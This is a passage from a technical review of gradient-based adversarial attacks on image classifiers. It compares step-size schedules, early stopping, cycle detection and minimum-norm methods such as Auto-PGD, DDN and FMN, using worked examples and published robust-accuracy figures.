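Compared with PGD at 100 steps, the schedule alone lowers the norm by 28%, stopping alone by 34%, and the two together by 65%. Li and colleagues attribute the 65% reduction to the two changes reinforcing each other. This holds in proportional terms, since the norm would have been about 1.15 rather than 0.86 if each change had kept its percentage effect when combined. But there is little sign of it in absolute terms, where the separate reductions add up to 1.53, almost the same as the joint reduction of 1.58.

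Stopping early probably cannot bring the $\ell_2$ norm much below 1.60 here, because PGD's first step is already nearly that long. With whole-number step sizes, that step moves every value with a nonzero gradient by at least one grey level. Changing every value by one level gives a norm of 1.52, and the measured 1.60 is only 5% higher. This comparison is arithmetic on published averages, and Li and colleagues don't make it. It suggests that the waste remaining after early stopping came mostly from the step size.

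The average of 9.9 steps complicates this explanation because it means that some images took more than one step. Most images may have stopped after one step while a minority ran for much longer, or sign flips may have kept moving values back towards the original, so that a later stop had a similar norm. The averages fit either account. They make a random start unlikely, however, because a uniformly random point within a budget of two levels already has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.76.

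The schedule alone has the opposite weakness. Its steps are short enough for the attack to stop close to the boundary, but without a stopping rule the attack takes all 100 steps and the perturbation norm rises to 1.75. Stopping when the classifier first errs, at step 56 on average, halves the norm.

### The first error and the nearest one

The first error on an attack's path need not be the one nearest to the original image. PGD-Imp's longest runs reached an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.61, so the first errors found with the standard settings were, on average, at least 45% farther from the original image than necessary.

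Part of the excess comes from the length of the last step, which smaller steps reduce. Another part comes from the direction of the path, and smaller steps may not help with that. Take an image with two input values and two rival classes, A and B. Class A trails the true class by 4 logits, and its deficit shrinks by $3\delta_1 + 3\delta_2$. Class B trails by 6, and its deficit shrinks by $8\delta_1 - 6\delta_2$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each rival by its current probability $p_k$:

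$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, \nabla_x (z_k - z_y).$$

At the start, A is about 7.4 times as probable as B, because $e^{6-4} \approx 7.4$. A therefore has more influence than B on the gradient for the second value, so both gradient signs are positive and the attack raises both values. It reaches A at an $\ell_\infty$ norm of $4/6$, or about 0.67, and stops. Raising the first value and lowering the second would have reached B at $6/14$, or about 0.43. Even infinitely small steps would end at 0.67, because moving towards A increases A's share of the gradient. A separate targeted attack on each class would find B, but would require 999 attacks per image on ImageNet.

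A line search corrects overshoot along a single direction. It takes a successful perturbation $\delta$, tests $x + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$, and keeps halving the interval between the last correctly labelled point and the last mislabelled one. Each halving takes one forward pass. In the linear example where PGD ended at an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 3 although 1.43 was enough, six halvings would bring the norm within 0.05 of the minimum. On a flat boundary, a line search after a full PGD run can therefore replace both small steps and early stopping. In the example with two rivals, it would return to the same point on A's boundary, since B lies in another direction. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, which may not be the nearest.

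Rounding limits this method too. Bu and colleagues tested two iterated sign attacks in Foolbox, a software library that by default adds a binary search back towards the original image. Rounding undid 90% of each attack's successes when the search was used, but none when it was turned off. The search had replaced whole-level changes with fractional ones and left the images right next to the boundary. Testing the rounded image at each step of the search would prevent such losses.

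For a typical PGD-Imp result, even a line search that tests rounded images cannot reduce the norm. Each changed value differs from the original by one level, so shrinking the perturbation by less than half gives the same image after rounding, and shrinking it by more than half gives the original. The only way to reduce the norm is to change fewer values. An $\ell_2$ norm of 0.89 corresponds to about 51,500 changed values. If an attacker could restore half of them and the image stayed misclassified, the norm would fall to 0.63, close to what the much longer runs achieved. The one-value-at-a-time search from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* could in principle find values to restore, although that paper used it to repair failed examples.

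An attack can also continue after the first error and keep the smallest perturbation that caused an error. PGD-Imp would probably gain little from this, because its later steps keep raising the loss and grow longer. This is more useful in attacks that move back towards the original input after an error, as many minimum-norm attacks do.

### Why examples near the boundary are fragile

On the decision boundary, the true class and the most probable wrong class have equal probabilities, so neither can exceed 50%. An attack that stops just past the boundary therefore produces an error with low confidence. If all other classes have negligible probability and the wrong class leads by 0.1 logits, its probability is 52.5%, and any later change to the image that reduces this lead by more than 0.1 logits restores the correct label.

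Rounding is a mild change of this kind, but it can easily undo an attack. Bu and colleagues tested, among others, a black-box attack that starts from an image with the wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong, so it ends close to the boundary by design. Rounding reduced its success rate from 100% to 28%.

C&W has a confidence setting that requires the wrong class to lead by a chosen margin in logits. When Bu and colleagues raised it, more examples survived rounding. Raising a similar setting in ZOO, a black-box attack, did not work. Allowing larger overall perturbations helped one of the four attacks they tried it on. The adjustments that worked generally required larger perturbations or more queries.

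PGD-Imp's examples survive rounding by construction, but the rule guarantees nothing about stronger compression, and Li and colleagues report no test of it. JPEG compression is likely to be a problem because it converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds each one to a multiple of a fixed step. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, these steps range from 10 to 121. If a third of the values in a block change by one level, the typical change per coefficient is about 0.6, at most 6% of a rounding step. Most coefficients for fine detail in a photograph are close to zero, and JPEG stores them as zero with or without a change this small. This rough calculation leaves out JPEG's treatment of colour and doesn't measure how many examples survive, but an example that only just fools the classifier will probably stop fooling it if compression removes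 much of the perturbation.

Stopping at the first error should also make transfer to other classifiers less likely, because their boundaries lie in different places. Li and colleagues tested PGD-Imp only on the network that supplied the gradients, so its transfer rate is unknown. Attacks designed for transfer make far larger changes. Zou and colleagues' attack changed values by about eight grey levels on average, more than 20 times the third of a level implied by PGD-Imp's norm on ResNet-50. This difference doesn't show how much change transfer requires, since Zou and colleagues did not try to minimize the perturbation.

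An attacker who needs a more robust example can take a few more steps after the first error, or wait until the wrong class leads by a set margin. Early-stopped examples are milder, which can help in adversarial training. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images from PGD runs that ended at the first error or a few steps later.

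## Step sizes that react to progress, and stopping when steps repeat

Stopping at the first error saves no steps on images where the attack never succeeds, which are often the majority when the classifier was trained to resist attacks. The attack runs to its last step on these images, and its failure can mean either that no error exists within the budget or that the attack missed one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to miss fewer errors by shortening the steps whenever progress stalls. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles!*, kept PGD's fixed step size and looked for the point after which more steps are useless.

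### How Auto-PGD sets its steps

Croce and Hein found three faults in PGD with a fixed step. A constant step doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and the results depend heavily on the step size. The attack also takes the same steps whether it has 25 iterations or 1,000, although its loss usually flattens out early. Finally, it never checks whether the loss is still rising. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the number of iterations.

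The first step has size $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the ball. From any starting point within the budget, a sign step of this size takes every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge. Such long steps explore widely, but they overreact when a gradient sign changes. Auto-PGD therefore adds momentum, which mixes part of the previous move into the new one:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha_t \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L)\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big).$$

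Suppose the budget is eight grey levels and the first step raises a pixel value by eight. If the sign of its gradient then flips, a plain step with the same step size takes the perturbation to $-8$, while Auto-PGD takes it to $-2$. If the sign keeps flipping, the plain steps alternate between $+8$ and $-8$, while Auto-PGD's swings settle at about $\pm 3.4$.

Auto-PGD can shorten the step only at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later gap is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and in a run of 1,000 they fall at 220, 410 and so on. This deals with the second fault, because a longer run explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly when the attack had more iterations, but it ended higher.

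At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

The first condition detects steps that are too long and keep overshooting their target. The second detects loops. For example, the loss might rise for four steps, fall back to its starting value on the fifth, and then repeat this pattern. The attack makes no progress, but the first condition never applies because 80% of the steps raise the loss.

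Auto-PGD also returns to the point with the highest loss so far whenever it halves the step. Shorter steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to start in the best area known. If every checkpoint halves the step, the last step in a run of 100 iterations has size $\varepsilon/128$. Even then, the step sizes add up to about 76 times the budget, ignoring momentum, while those in PGD-Imp add up to exactly the budget.

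These techniques help an attack find an error somewhere in the ball, but they are poor at finding one close to the original image. After the first step, nearly every pixel value differs from its original by the full $\varepsilon$. If Auto-PGD stopped on success, its perturbation would usually have an $\ell_\infty$ norm of eight grey levels on images where PGD-Imp succeeds with one, so a minimum-norm version has to vary the radius as well.

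### What the adaptive steps gain

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks built to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The six versions used steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ or $2\varepsilon$, with and without momentum, and every attack had five runs of 100 iterations. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD was a stronger attack than the best of the six on 32 networks, meaning that it reached a lower robust accuracy. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the most reliable fixed-step version, which used momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$.

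Individual networks vary widely around that average. The table gives the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under PGD without momentum and under Auto-PGD. Each row names the team that proposed the network's defence.

| Network | PGD, $\varepsilon/10$ | PGD, $\varepsilon/4$ | PGD, $2\varepsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
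| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

On the first two networks, a sensible fixed step comes within half a point of Auto-PGD. On the next two, a badly chosen step makes the network look 8 to 13 points more robust than it is, and the step that works well for one is the bad choice for the other. Auto-PGD comes close to the best fixed step on both without any tuning. Its main benefit therefore seems to be protection against choosing the wrong step, since it adds only a little strength on networks where a sensible fixed step already works well.

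On Zhang and Wang's network, Auto-PGD does nearly five points worse than PGD with the longest step. Croce and Hein suspect that defences of this kind distort the gradient so much that it becomes unreliable. If so, very long steps amount to a partly guided random search, and shortening them would weaken the attack.

### When fixed steps repeat

PGD with a fixed step can get stuck. Suppose an image has two values, the budget is eight grey levels and the step is two. Suppose also that the loss is highest at a change of $(12, 1)$, which is outside the ball, and decreases with distance from that point. Starting from $(0,0)$, PGD moves to $(2,2)$, $(4,0)$, $(6,2)$ and $(8,0)$. The next step would reach $(10,2)$, which the projection clips to $(8,2)$, and the one after that leads back to $(8,0)$. From then on, PGD alternates between these two points.

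Doldo and colleagues saw this happen often on robust images. With a fixed step and no randomness or momentum, the next perturbation depends only on the current one. Once a perturbation recurs, everything that followed it the first time must follow again. If the attack has tested each perturbation along the way and none fooled the classifier, none ever will. Their algorithm starts from a perturbation of zero and repeats the following:

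1. It takes one PGD step.
2. If the classifier errs, it stops and reports success.
3. If the new perturbation matches an earlier one, it stops and reports failure.
4. Otherwise it records the perturbation and continues, up to a maximum number of steps.

The argument does not hold for Auto-PGD or PGD-Imp. Both can return to an earlier perturbation and then take a different step from it, because the step size has changed or, in Auto-PGD, because momentum carries over from the previous step.

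A repeat must eventually occur because the number of possible perturbations is finite. With a step of $\varepsilon/4$, and ignoring the limits of the pixel range, each value can take only nine positions between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. But that number of perturbations is so large that this argument does not guarantee a repeat within the first thousand steps.

Storing a thousand perturbations of a 224 by 224 colour image would take about 600 megabytes in single precision. Doldo and colleagues instead store a hash of each one, a short number computed from its values. Their first version hashes the full list of values, which is slow because the data has to move from the graphics processor to the main processor. The faster version multiplies the perturbation by a random vector and hashes the single number that results. Two different perturbations could share a hash, which would stop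 the attack too soon, but this had no visible effect on the reported accuracies.

Cycle detection gives the same result as PGD, even when that result is wrong. In the example, suppose the classifier errs on any change within 4.05 levels of $(12,1)$. The change $(8,1)$ is within the budget and only 4 levels away, so it fools the classifier. The two points that PGD keeps returning to are each about 4.12 levels away, so they don't fool it. PGD would report the image as robust after a thousand steps, and cycle detection would do so after six. Halving the step once would have found the error, since a one-level step from $(8,0)$ leads to $(8,1)$.

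### What cycle detection saves

Doldo and colleagues tested 12 robust models on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes). They allowed up to 1,000 iterations per image and used steps of $\varepsilon/4$. On every model, robust accuracy was the same to two decimal places with and without cycle detection. Cycle detection cut the number of iterations by 42% to 96% on ten of the models and by less than 2% on the other two.

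The baseline already stopped on success, so these savings are additional. For ConvNeXt-L, one of the ImageNet models, attacking every correctly labelled image for the full 1,000 steps would take about 38.7 million iterations. Stopping on success reduces this to 29.1 million, and adding cycle detection reduces it to 2.7 million.

The fooled images contribute very little to these totals. They took a median of three iterations on 11 models and two on the other. With steps of one grey level, the median for an undefended ResNet-50 was also three. This makes it less likely that most of the PGD runs in the PGD-Imp experiment ended after a single step, although the budgets differed.

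On most models, PGD began to repeat within a hundred steps on the typical robust image. It took much longer on the network of Carmon and colleagues, averaging 542 iterations per unfooled image. Doldo and colleagues plotted two runs, one of which settled into a loop of two perturbations after 845 steps and the other into a loop of four after 934.

In another run on the same network, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors levelled off at about 0.7, so about 15% of the signs flip at each step if no gradient entry is exactly zero. The other 85% of the values must be at the edge of the ball, since a value whose sign never changes would otherwise keep moving.

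More input values don't seem to delay a repeat. An ImageNet image has about 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, yet four of the five ImageNet models averaged 81 to 98 iterations per unfooled image. The perturbation budget on ImageNet was half as large, and the loss is probably closer to linear in a smaller ball, so fewer gradient signs would flip.

On the two models with almost no savings, the attack averaged 983 iterations per unfooled image. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists both as ensembles of two networks joined by a third that mixes their outputs. Perhaps the mixing keeps some gradient signs changing, since a single different value is enough to prevent an exact repeat. Hashing slowed the attack on these two models by 1.9% and 0.3%. It also offset part of the gain on the network of Carmon and colleagues, where the attack ran 46% fewer iterations but took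 only 35% less time.

### Does fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD?

Doldo and colleagues also claim that PGD with a fixed step is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. They compared the two on seven CIFAR models, using cross-entropy as the loss and up to 500 iterations per image. Auto-PGD split the iterations into five runs of 100 from random starts, while PGD used a single run with cycle detection. The last column gives RobustBench's figures for AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that includes Auto-PGD.

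| Model | Auto-PGD | Fixed-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ensemble, 85.21% clean accuracy (CIFAR-100) | 56.48% | 45.02% | 38.72% |
| Mixed ensemble, 80.18% clean accuracy (CIFAR-100) | 51.01% | 40.30% | 35.15% |
| XCiT-L12 (CIFAR-100) | 38.46% | 38.93% | 35.08% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 48.41% | 48.19% | 42.67% |
| Carmon and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 69.35% | 62.02% | 59.53% |
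| XCiT-L12 (CIFAR-10) | 70.09% | 59.05% | 57.58% |
| PreActResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 58.38% | 59.61% | 56.66% |

PGD is the stronger attack on five of the seven, by more than seven points on four of them. But the Auto-PGD result for the network of Carmon and colleagues contradicts an earlier measurement. Croce and Hein attacked the same network with the same loss and budget, also in five runs of 100 iterations, and Auto-PGD left a robust accuracy of 61.47%. Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, nearly eight points higher. The PGD results from the two papers agree closely, at 61.86% and 62.02%.

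The 69.35% is also suspicious because Square Attack, a black-box method that changes pixels at random and keeps the changes that help, reduced this network's accuracy to 66.63% in Croce and Hein's tests. An attack with full access to the gradients should do at least as well. RobustBench lists 59.53% under AutoAttack, which agrees with Croce and Hein but isn't conclusive on its own, because other attacks in the ensemble could account for the lower figure.

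It is unclear what went wrong. Doldo and colleagues used AutoAttack's own implementation of Auto-PGD and don't mention the earlier result. The attack cannot have been broken throughout, because their 48.41% for the WideResNet-70-16 is close to an independent measurement. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports 48.12% for a network with the same architecture and clean accuracy, after a single run of 100 steps. Architecture doesn't obviously explain the problem either, since Auto-PGD did 11 points worse than PGD on the CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-L12 but slightly better on the CIFAR-100 version. A fault in how some of the models were set up for the attack seems more likely to me than a weakness in Auto-PGD, but nobody appears to have published a reply that would confirm it.

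Two results look wrong, the one on Carmon and colleagues' network and the similar one on the CIFAR-10 XCiT-L12. Excluding them leaves five models. On three of these the attacks are close, with Auto-PGD ahead by 0.5 points on one, ahead by 1.2 on another and behind by 0.2 on the third, much as would be expected from Croce and Hein's results. On the other two, the mixed ensembles, PGD leads by 11 points. That lead could be real, since these networks also behaved unusually under cycle detection, but it should be checked with an independent run of Auto-PGD.

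Doldo and colleagues also object that Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with too weak a version of PGD. An attack that detects cycles can jump to a new random start as soon as it gets stuck, which makes better use of the same number of iterations. The idea is sound, but the gain is small. On the network of Carmon and colleagues, PGD with these restarts left accuracy at 61.92%, no better than the 61.86% from Croce and Hein's baseline.

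The choice of loss can matter far more than the choice of steps. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves this loss unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD and all six versions of PGD left exactly 78.94% with cross-entropy. With DLR, Auto-PGD left 44.50%.

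Doldo and colleagues report only marginal differences between the two losses. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found a larger difference on the WideResNet-70-16, where switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered robust accuracy from 48.12% to 43.92%. They then combined the losses, using cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the main run, which lowered it to 43.14%. Taking a few preliminary steps away from the tenth most probable class brought it to 42.88%. Running a targeted attack on several classes in turn brought it to 42.70%, but took almost six times as long. None of these variants changed Auto-PGD's step-size rule.

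### Convergence and newer adaptive steps

Recent theory explains why sign steps of fixed size keep circling. The sign of a gradient entry $g_i$ equals $g_i/|g_i|$, so a sign step is an ordinary gradient step in which value $i$ has its own step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$. As the gradient shrinks near a peak of the loss, this effective step size grows without limit, when it should shrink.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, correct this by never letting the multiplier for a value increase. Their attack replaces the gradient with a running sum $m$ of past gradients, each scaled to an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, and computes

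$$d_{t,i} = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

The attack then moves value $i$ by $\alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, m_{t+1,i}$ and clips the result to the ball. Here $\gamma$ is a constant. Because $\alpha_t$ does not depend on the total number of steps, an attacker can extend a run without changing the steps already taken, which PGD-Imp's schedule doesn't allow.

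For a concave loss, they prove that the gap between the highest loss in the ball and the loss at the average of all visited points shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so taking a hundred times as many steps reduces the guaranteed gap tenfold. The proof has limited bearing on real attacks because the attack returns its last point rather than the average, and because cross-entropy is not concave even for a linear classifier with two classes, where it is convex. Tao and colleagues defend the concavity assumption by pointing out that a successful example has a higher loss than the original and lies close to it, but a convex function can also rise between two nearby points.

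Their experiments concern transfer between networks. With gradients from ResNet-50, the basic iterated sign attack fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1% of images after two iterations and 15.5% after 20. They attribute the decline to steps that don't decay. Another possible cause is that the longer attack fits ResNet-50's boundary too closely, which can happen even when the attack converges. The result doesn't show whether decaying steps would find more errors on the network that supplies the gradients.

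*Attention Hijacking* (2026) provides some direct evidence from attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. With a fixed step size, the loss began to oscillate after 100 to 200 iterations, and the attack alternated between success and failure. Reducing the step size during the run steadied the attack, but the comparison covers only five selected examples.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still uses a fixed step of $\varepsilon/4$. It runs PGD for 20 iterations and takes the levelling-off of the loss as a sign that 20 are enough. That may be adequate for studying the path of an attack, but the loss can level off even when PGD hasn't found the worst perturbation. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD's loss levelled off below Auto-PGD's at every step size they tried. In the two-value example, the loss stays constant from the fourth step on, although the point that fools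 the classifier is one grey level away.

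## Searching for the smallest radius, and other minimum-norm methods

After finding a perturbation that causes an error, a minimum-norm attack uses it as the starting point in a search for a smaller one, which PGD, PGD-Imp and Auto-PGD don't do. Some minimum-norm attacks shrink the radius of the ball after every success and enlarge it after every failure, so that the search settles around the decision boundary. Others use no ball, and either add the perturbation's size to the loss as a penalty or estimate where the boundary lies and step towards it.

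### Separating direction from size

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, introduced the first attack of this kind discussed here. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) works in $\ell_2$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss determines the direction of the perturbation, and the predicted label alone determines its size:

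$$\tilde\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + \alpha_k \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}, \qquad
\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } x+\delta_{k-1} \text{ is misclassified} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad
\delta_k = \varepsilon_k \frac{\tilde\delta_k}{\|\tilde\delta_k\|_2}.$$

The attack then clips the image to the valid pixel range and, in the published experiments, rounds it to whole grey levels. After a fixed number of iterations, it returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier. The radius starts at 1, $\gamma$ is 0.05, and the step size $\alpha_k$ falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve.

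The last formula rescales every perturbation to norm $\varepsilon_k$, so a long step only turns the perturbation more sharply and can't carry the image far past the boundary. In PGD the step size controls both the search direction and the overshoot, while in DDN the overshoot depends on $\gamma$.

In the linear example with margin 10 and gradient $(3,4)$, the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation has norm 2. DDN's radius grows by 5% per step and first exceeds 2 at step 15, where it is 2.079. It then shrinks to 1.975, which fails, and grows to 2.074, which succeeds. Each shrink-and-grow pair multiplies the radius by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, so the successful radius falls by 0.25% every two steps and reaches 2.002 at step 45.

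Rony and colleagues chose $\gamma$ to suit 8-bit images. The smallest change to such an image is one grey level in one value, and a perturbation of a single value rounds to this change if its norm is below 1.5 levels. Shrinking the radius from 1 to 1.5/255 in 100 steps requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.05.

In 2018 tests on ImageNet, DDN fooled the Inception-v3 network on 99.6% of images within 100 iterations, with a mean $\ell_2$ norm of 0.38 after rounding. PGD-Imp averaged 0.89 on ResNet-50. The networks and image sizes differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the two attacks, but they suggest what DDN gains by following the gradient itself instead of its sign. A rounded perturbation of norm 0.38 can change at most about 9,500 values, or 3.6% of an Inception-v3 input, because each changed value differs by at least one level. PGD-Imp's norm corresponds to changes in about a third of the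 values. However, DDN computes 100 gradients per image, while PGD-Imp computes 34 on average.

### Fast Minimum-Norm, step by step

DDN forces every perturbation's norm to equal the current radius. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that this hinders the search in other norms, especially norms that favour changing few values. Their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), lets the perturbation lie anywhere inside the ball and works in $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. It also replaces cross-entropy with the margin $m$, which is less prone to vanishing gradients.

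FMN starts with $\delta_0 = 0$ and no stored solution. At iteration $k$ it computes the margin $m$ of the current image and its gradient $g$. If the image is misclassified and $\delta_{k-1}$ is the smallest successful perturbation so far, FMN stores it as $\delta^\star$. It then sets the radius by one of three rules:

$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases}
\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \dfrac{m}{\|g\|_q} & \text{if } m \ge 0 \text{ and no perturbation has succeeded yet} \\[2mm]
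(1+\gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } m \ge 0 \text{ but an earlier perturbation succeeded} \\[1mm]
\min\big((1-\gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1},\ \|\delta^\star\|_p\big) & \text{if } m < 0.
\end{cases}$$

The fraction in the first rule estimates the distance from the current image to the decision boundary, treating the boundary as flat. Adding it to the perturbation's norm gives a ball large enough to contain the nearest point on the estimated boundary, which avoids DDN's slow growth from an arbitrary starting radius. The second rule applies once FMN has crossed the boundary and fallen back, when the radius is probably only slightly too small. The third shrinks the ball after a success and keeps its radius no larger than the norm of the smallest successful perturbation found so far.

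Next comes a step that reduces the margin, followed by projection onto the ball of radius $\varepsilon_k$ and clipping to the pixel range:

$$\delta_k = \Pi_{\varepsilon_k}\!\left( \delta_{k-1} - \alpha_k \frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \right).$$

Both $\gamma_k$ and $\alpha_k$ decay along a cosine curve. For $\gamma_k$ the formula is

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right),$$

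where $K$ is the total number of iterations. Pintor and colleagues used 1,000 iterations, with $\gamma$ starting at 0.05 or 0.3 and ending at 0.0001. Early changes of radius are therefore coarse, and the last ones are about a hundredth of a percent. FMN returns $\delta^\star$.

A small example with a curved boundary shows how the rules work together. Suppose that an image has two values and the margin is

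$$m(\delta) = 10 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2 - \delta_1^2.$$

The smallest successful $\ell_2$ perturbation is about $(1.40, 0.96)$, with norm 1.697. The table shows FMN with $\gamma_0 = 0.05$, $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $K = 1{,}000$, ignoring the pixel range. The cosine decay is negligible over the first seven steps.

| Step | Radius | Perturbation after the step | Its norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
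| 1 | 2.000 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.000 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 1.800 | (1.20, 1.35) | 1.800 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 1.710 | (1.23, 1.19) | 1.710 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.796 | (1.35, 1.18) | 1.796 | −0.61 |
| 5 | 1.706 | (1.32, 1.07) | 1.706 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 1.620 | (1.28, 0.99) | 1.620 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 1.701 | (1.36, 1.02) | 1.701 | −0.02 |

At the start the gradient has length 5, so the first radius is $10/5 = 2$. The first step has length 1 and stays inside the ball. At the new point the margin is 4.64 and the gradient has length 5.8, so the new radius is $1 + 4.64/5.8 = 1.8$. The second step ends on the edge of that ball, on the wrong side of the boundary.

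An attack that stopped on success would return this perturbation, whose norm is 6% above the minimum, but FMN continues. A radius of 1.710 fails at step 3, yet the smaller radius of 1.706 succeeds at step 5 because the direction has improved. The margin falls increasingly fast as the first value grows, and each step turns the perturbation further in that direction. After seven steps, the best norm is within 0.3% of the minimum. A line search back from the first success would have kept the original direction and stopped at about 1.74.

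In $\ell_2$, the perturbation stops turning when it points in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. This can happen at a point that is only locally the closest. In the earlier example with two rival classes, the margin initially depends on class A, so FMN moves toward A and settles at an $\ell_\infty$ norm of about 0.67, although class B is only 0.43 away. Pintor and colleagues partly address this by allowing FMN to start from an image that already belongs to another class. Ten bisection steps along the line between that image and the original first bring the starting point close to the boundary. Starting from an image of class B might lead the search to the nearer solution.

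In $\ell_\infty$, the step needs much larger values of $\alpha$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pintor and colleagues tried starting values of 10, 100 and 1,000. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gradient step of $\ell_2$ length 100 changes a typical value by about 1.8, nearly twice the full pixel range. Projection then clips most values to the edge of the ball, so the result is practically a sign step. As $\alpha_k$ decays towards 0.00001, the steps become short enough to preserve the relative sizes of the gradient's components.

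### What the moving radius costs and gains

Unlike PGD with early stopping, FMN and DDN run for their full number of iterations on every image. FMN also needs starting and final values for two decaying rates and, like PGD-Imp, it needs the total number of steps in advance. But much of the run may be unnecessary. In all 14 of Pintor and colleagues' 2021 tests in $\ell_\infty$, FMN came within 10% of its final median norm in 5 to 34 iterations.

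The extra computation gives a separate distance for each image. Counting how many distances exceed each budget gives the whole robustness curve from one run, whereas a PGD run at a fixed budget gives one point on it.

On undefended networks, many of the perturbations that FMN finds are too small to store in an 8-bit file. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN fooled ResNet-18 on 55% of ImageNet images within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.0004, though that share may include images the network already misclassified. The budget is about a tenth of a grey level, so rounding would restore all these images to the originals. DDN avoids this problem by rounding at every iteration, and an implementation of FMN could do the same.

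### What tuning FMN adds

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) rebuilt FMN so that users can swap its parts. The loss can be the margin, cross-entropy or the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The optimiser can be plain gradient descent or an adaptive method (Adam or AdaMax). Plain gradient descent can use either a cosine schedule or a rule that cuts an image's step size when its loss stops improving. In $\ell_\infty$, the new version takes true sign steps.

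Mura and colleagues also removed the first-order estimate of the radius. Their version starts with an infinite radius, so nothing constrains the perturbation until the attack first succeeds. In their preliminary experiments, the estimate saved some early queries but barely affected the final result.

The possible parts combine into 12 configurations. Mura and colleagues tuned the settings of each one by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. They ran 32 trials per configuration, the first eight at spread-out settings, to find the settings that gave the smallest median perturbation. They then tested the best configurations on 1,000 separate images for each of 12 robust networks.

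Tuning FMN made it a stronger attack than the default. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, at a budget of eight grey levels, the configuration that ranked first in the search reduced robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than default FMN did. On three ImageNet networks, at four grey levels, the difference was 1.9 to 2.6 points.

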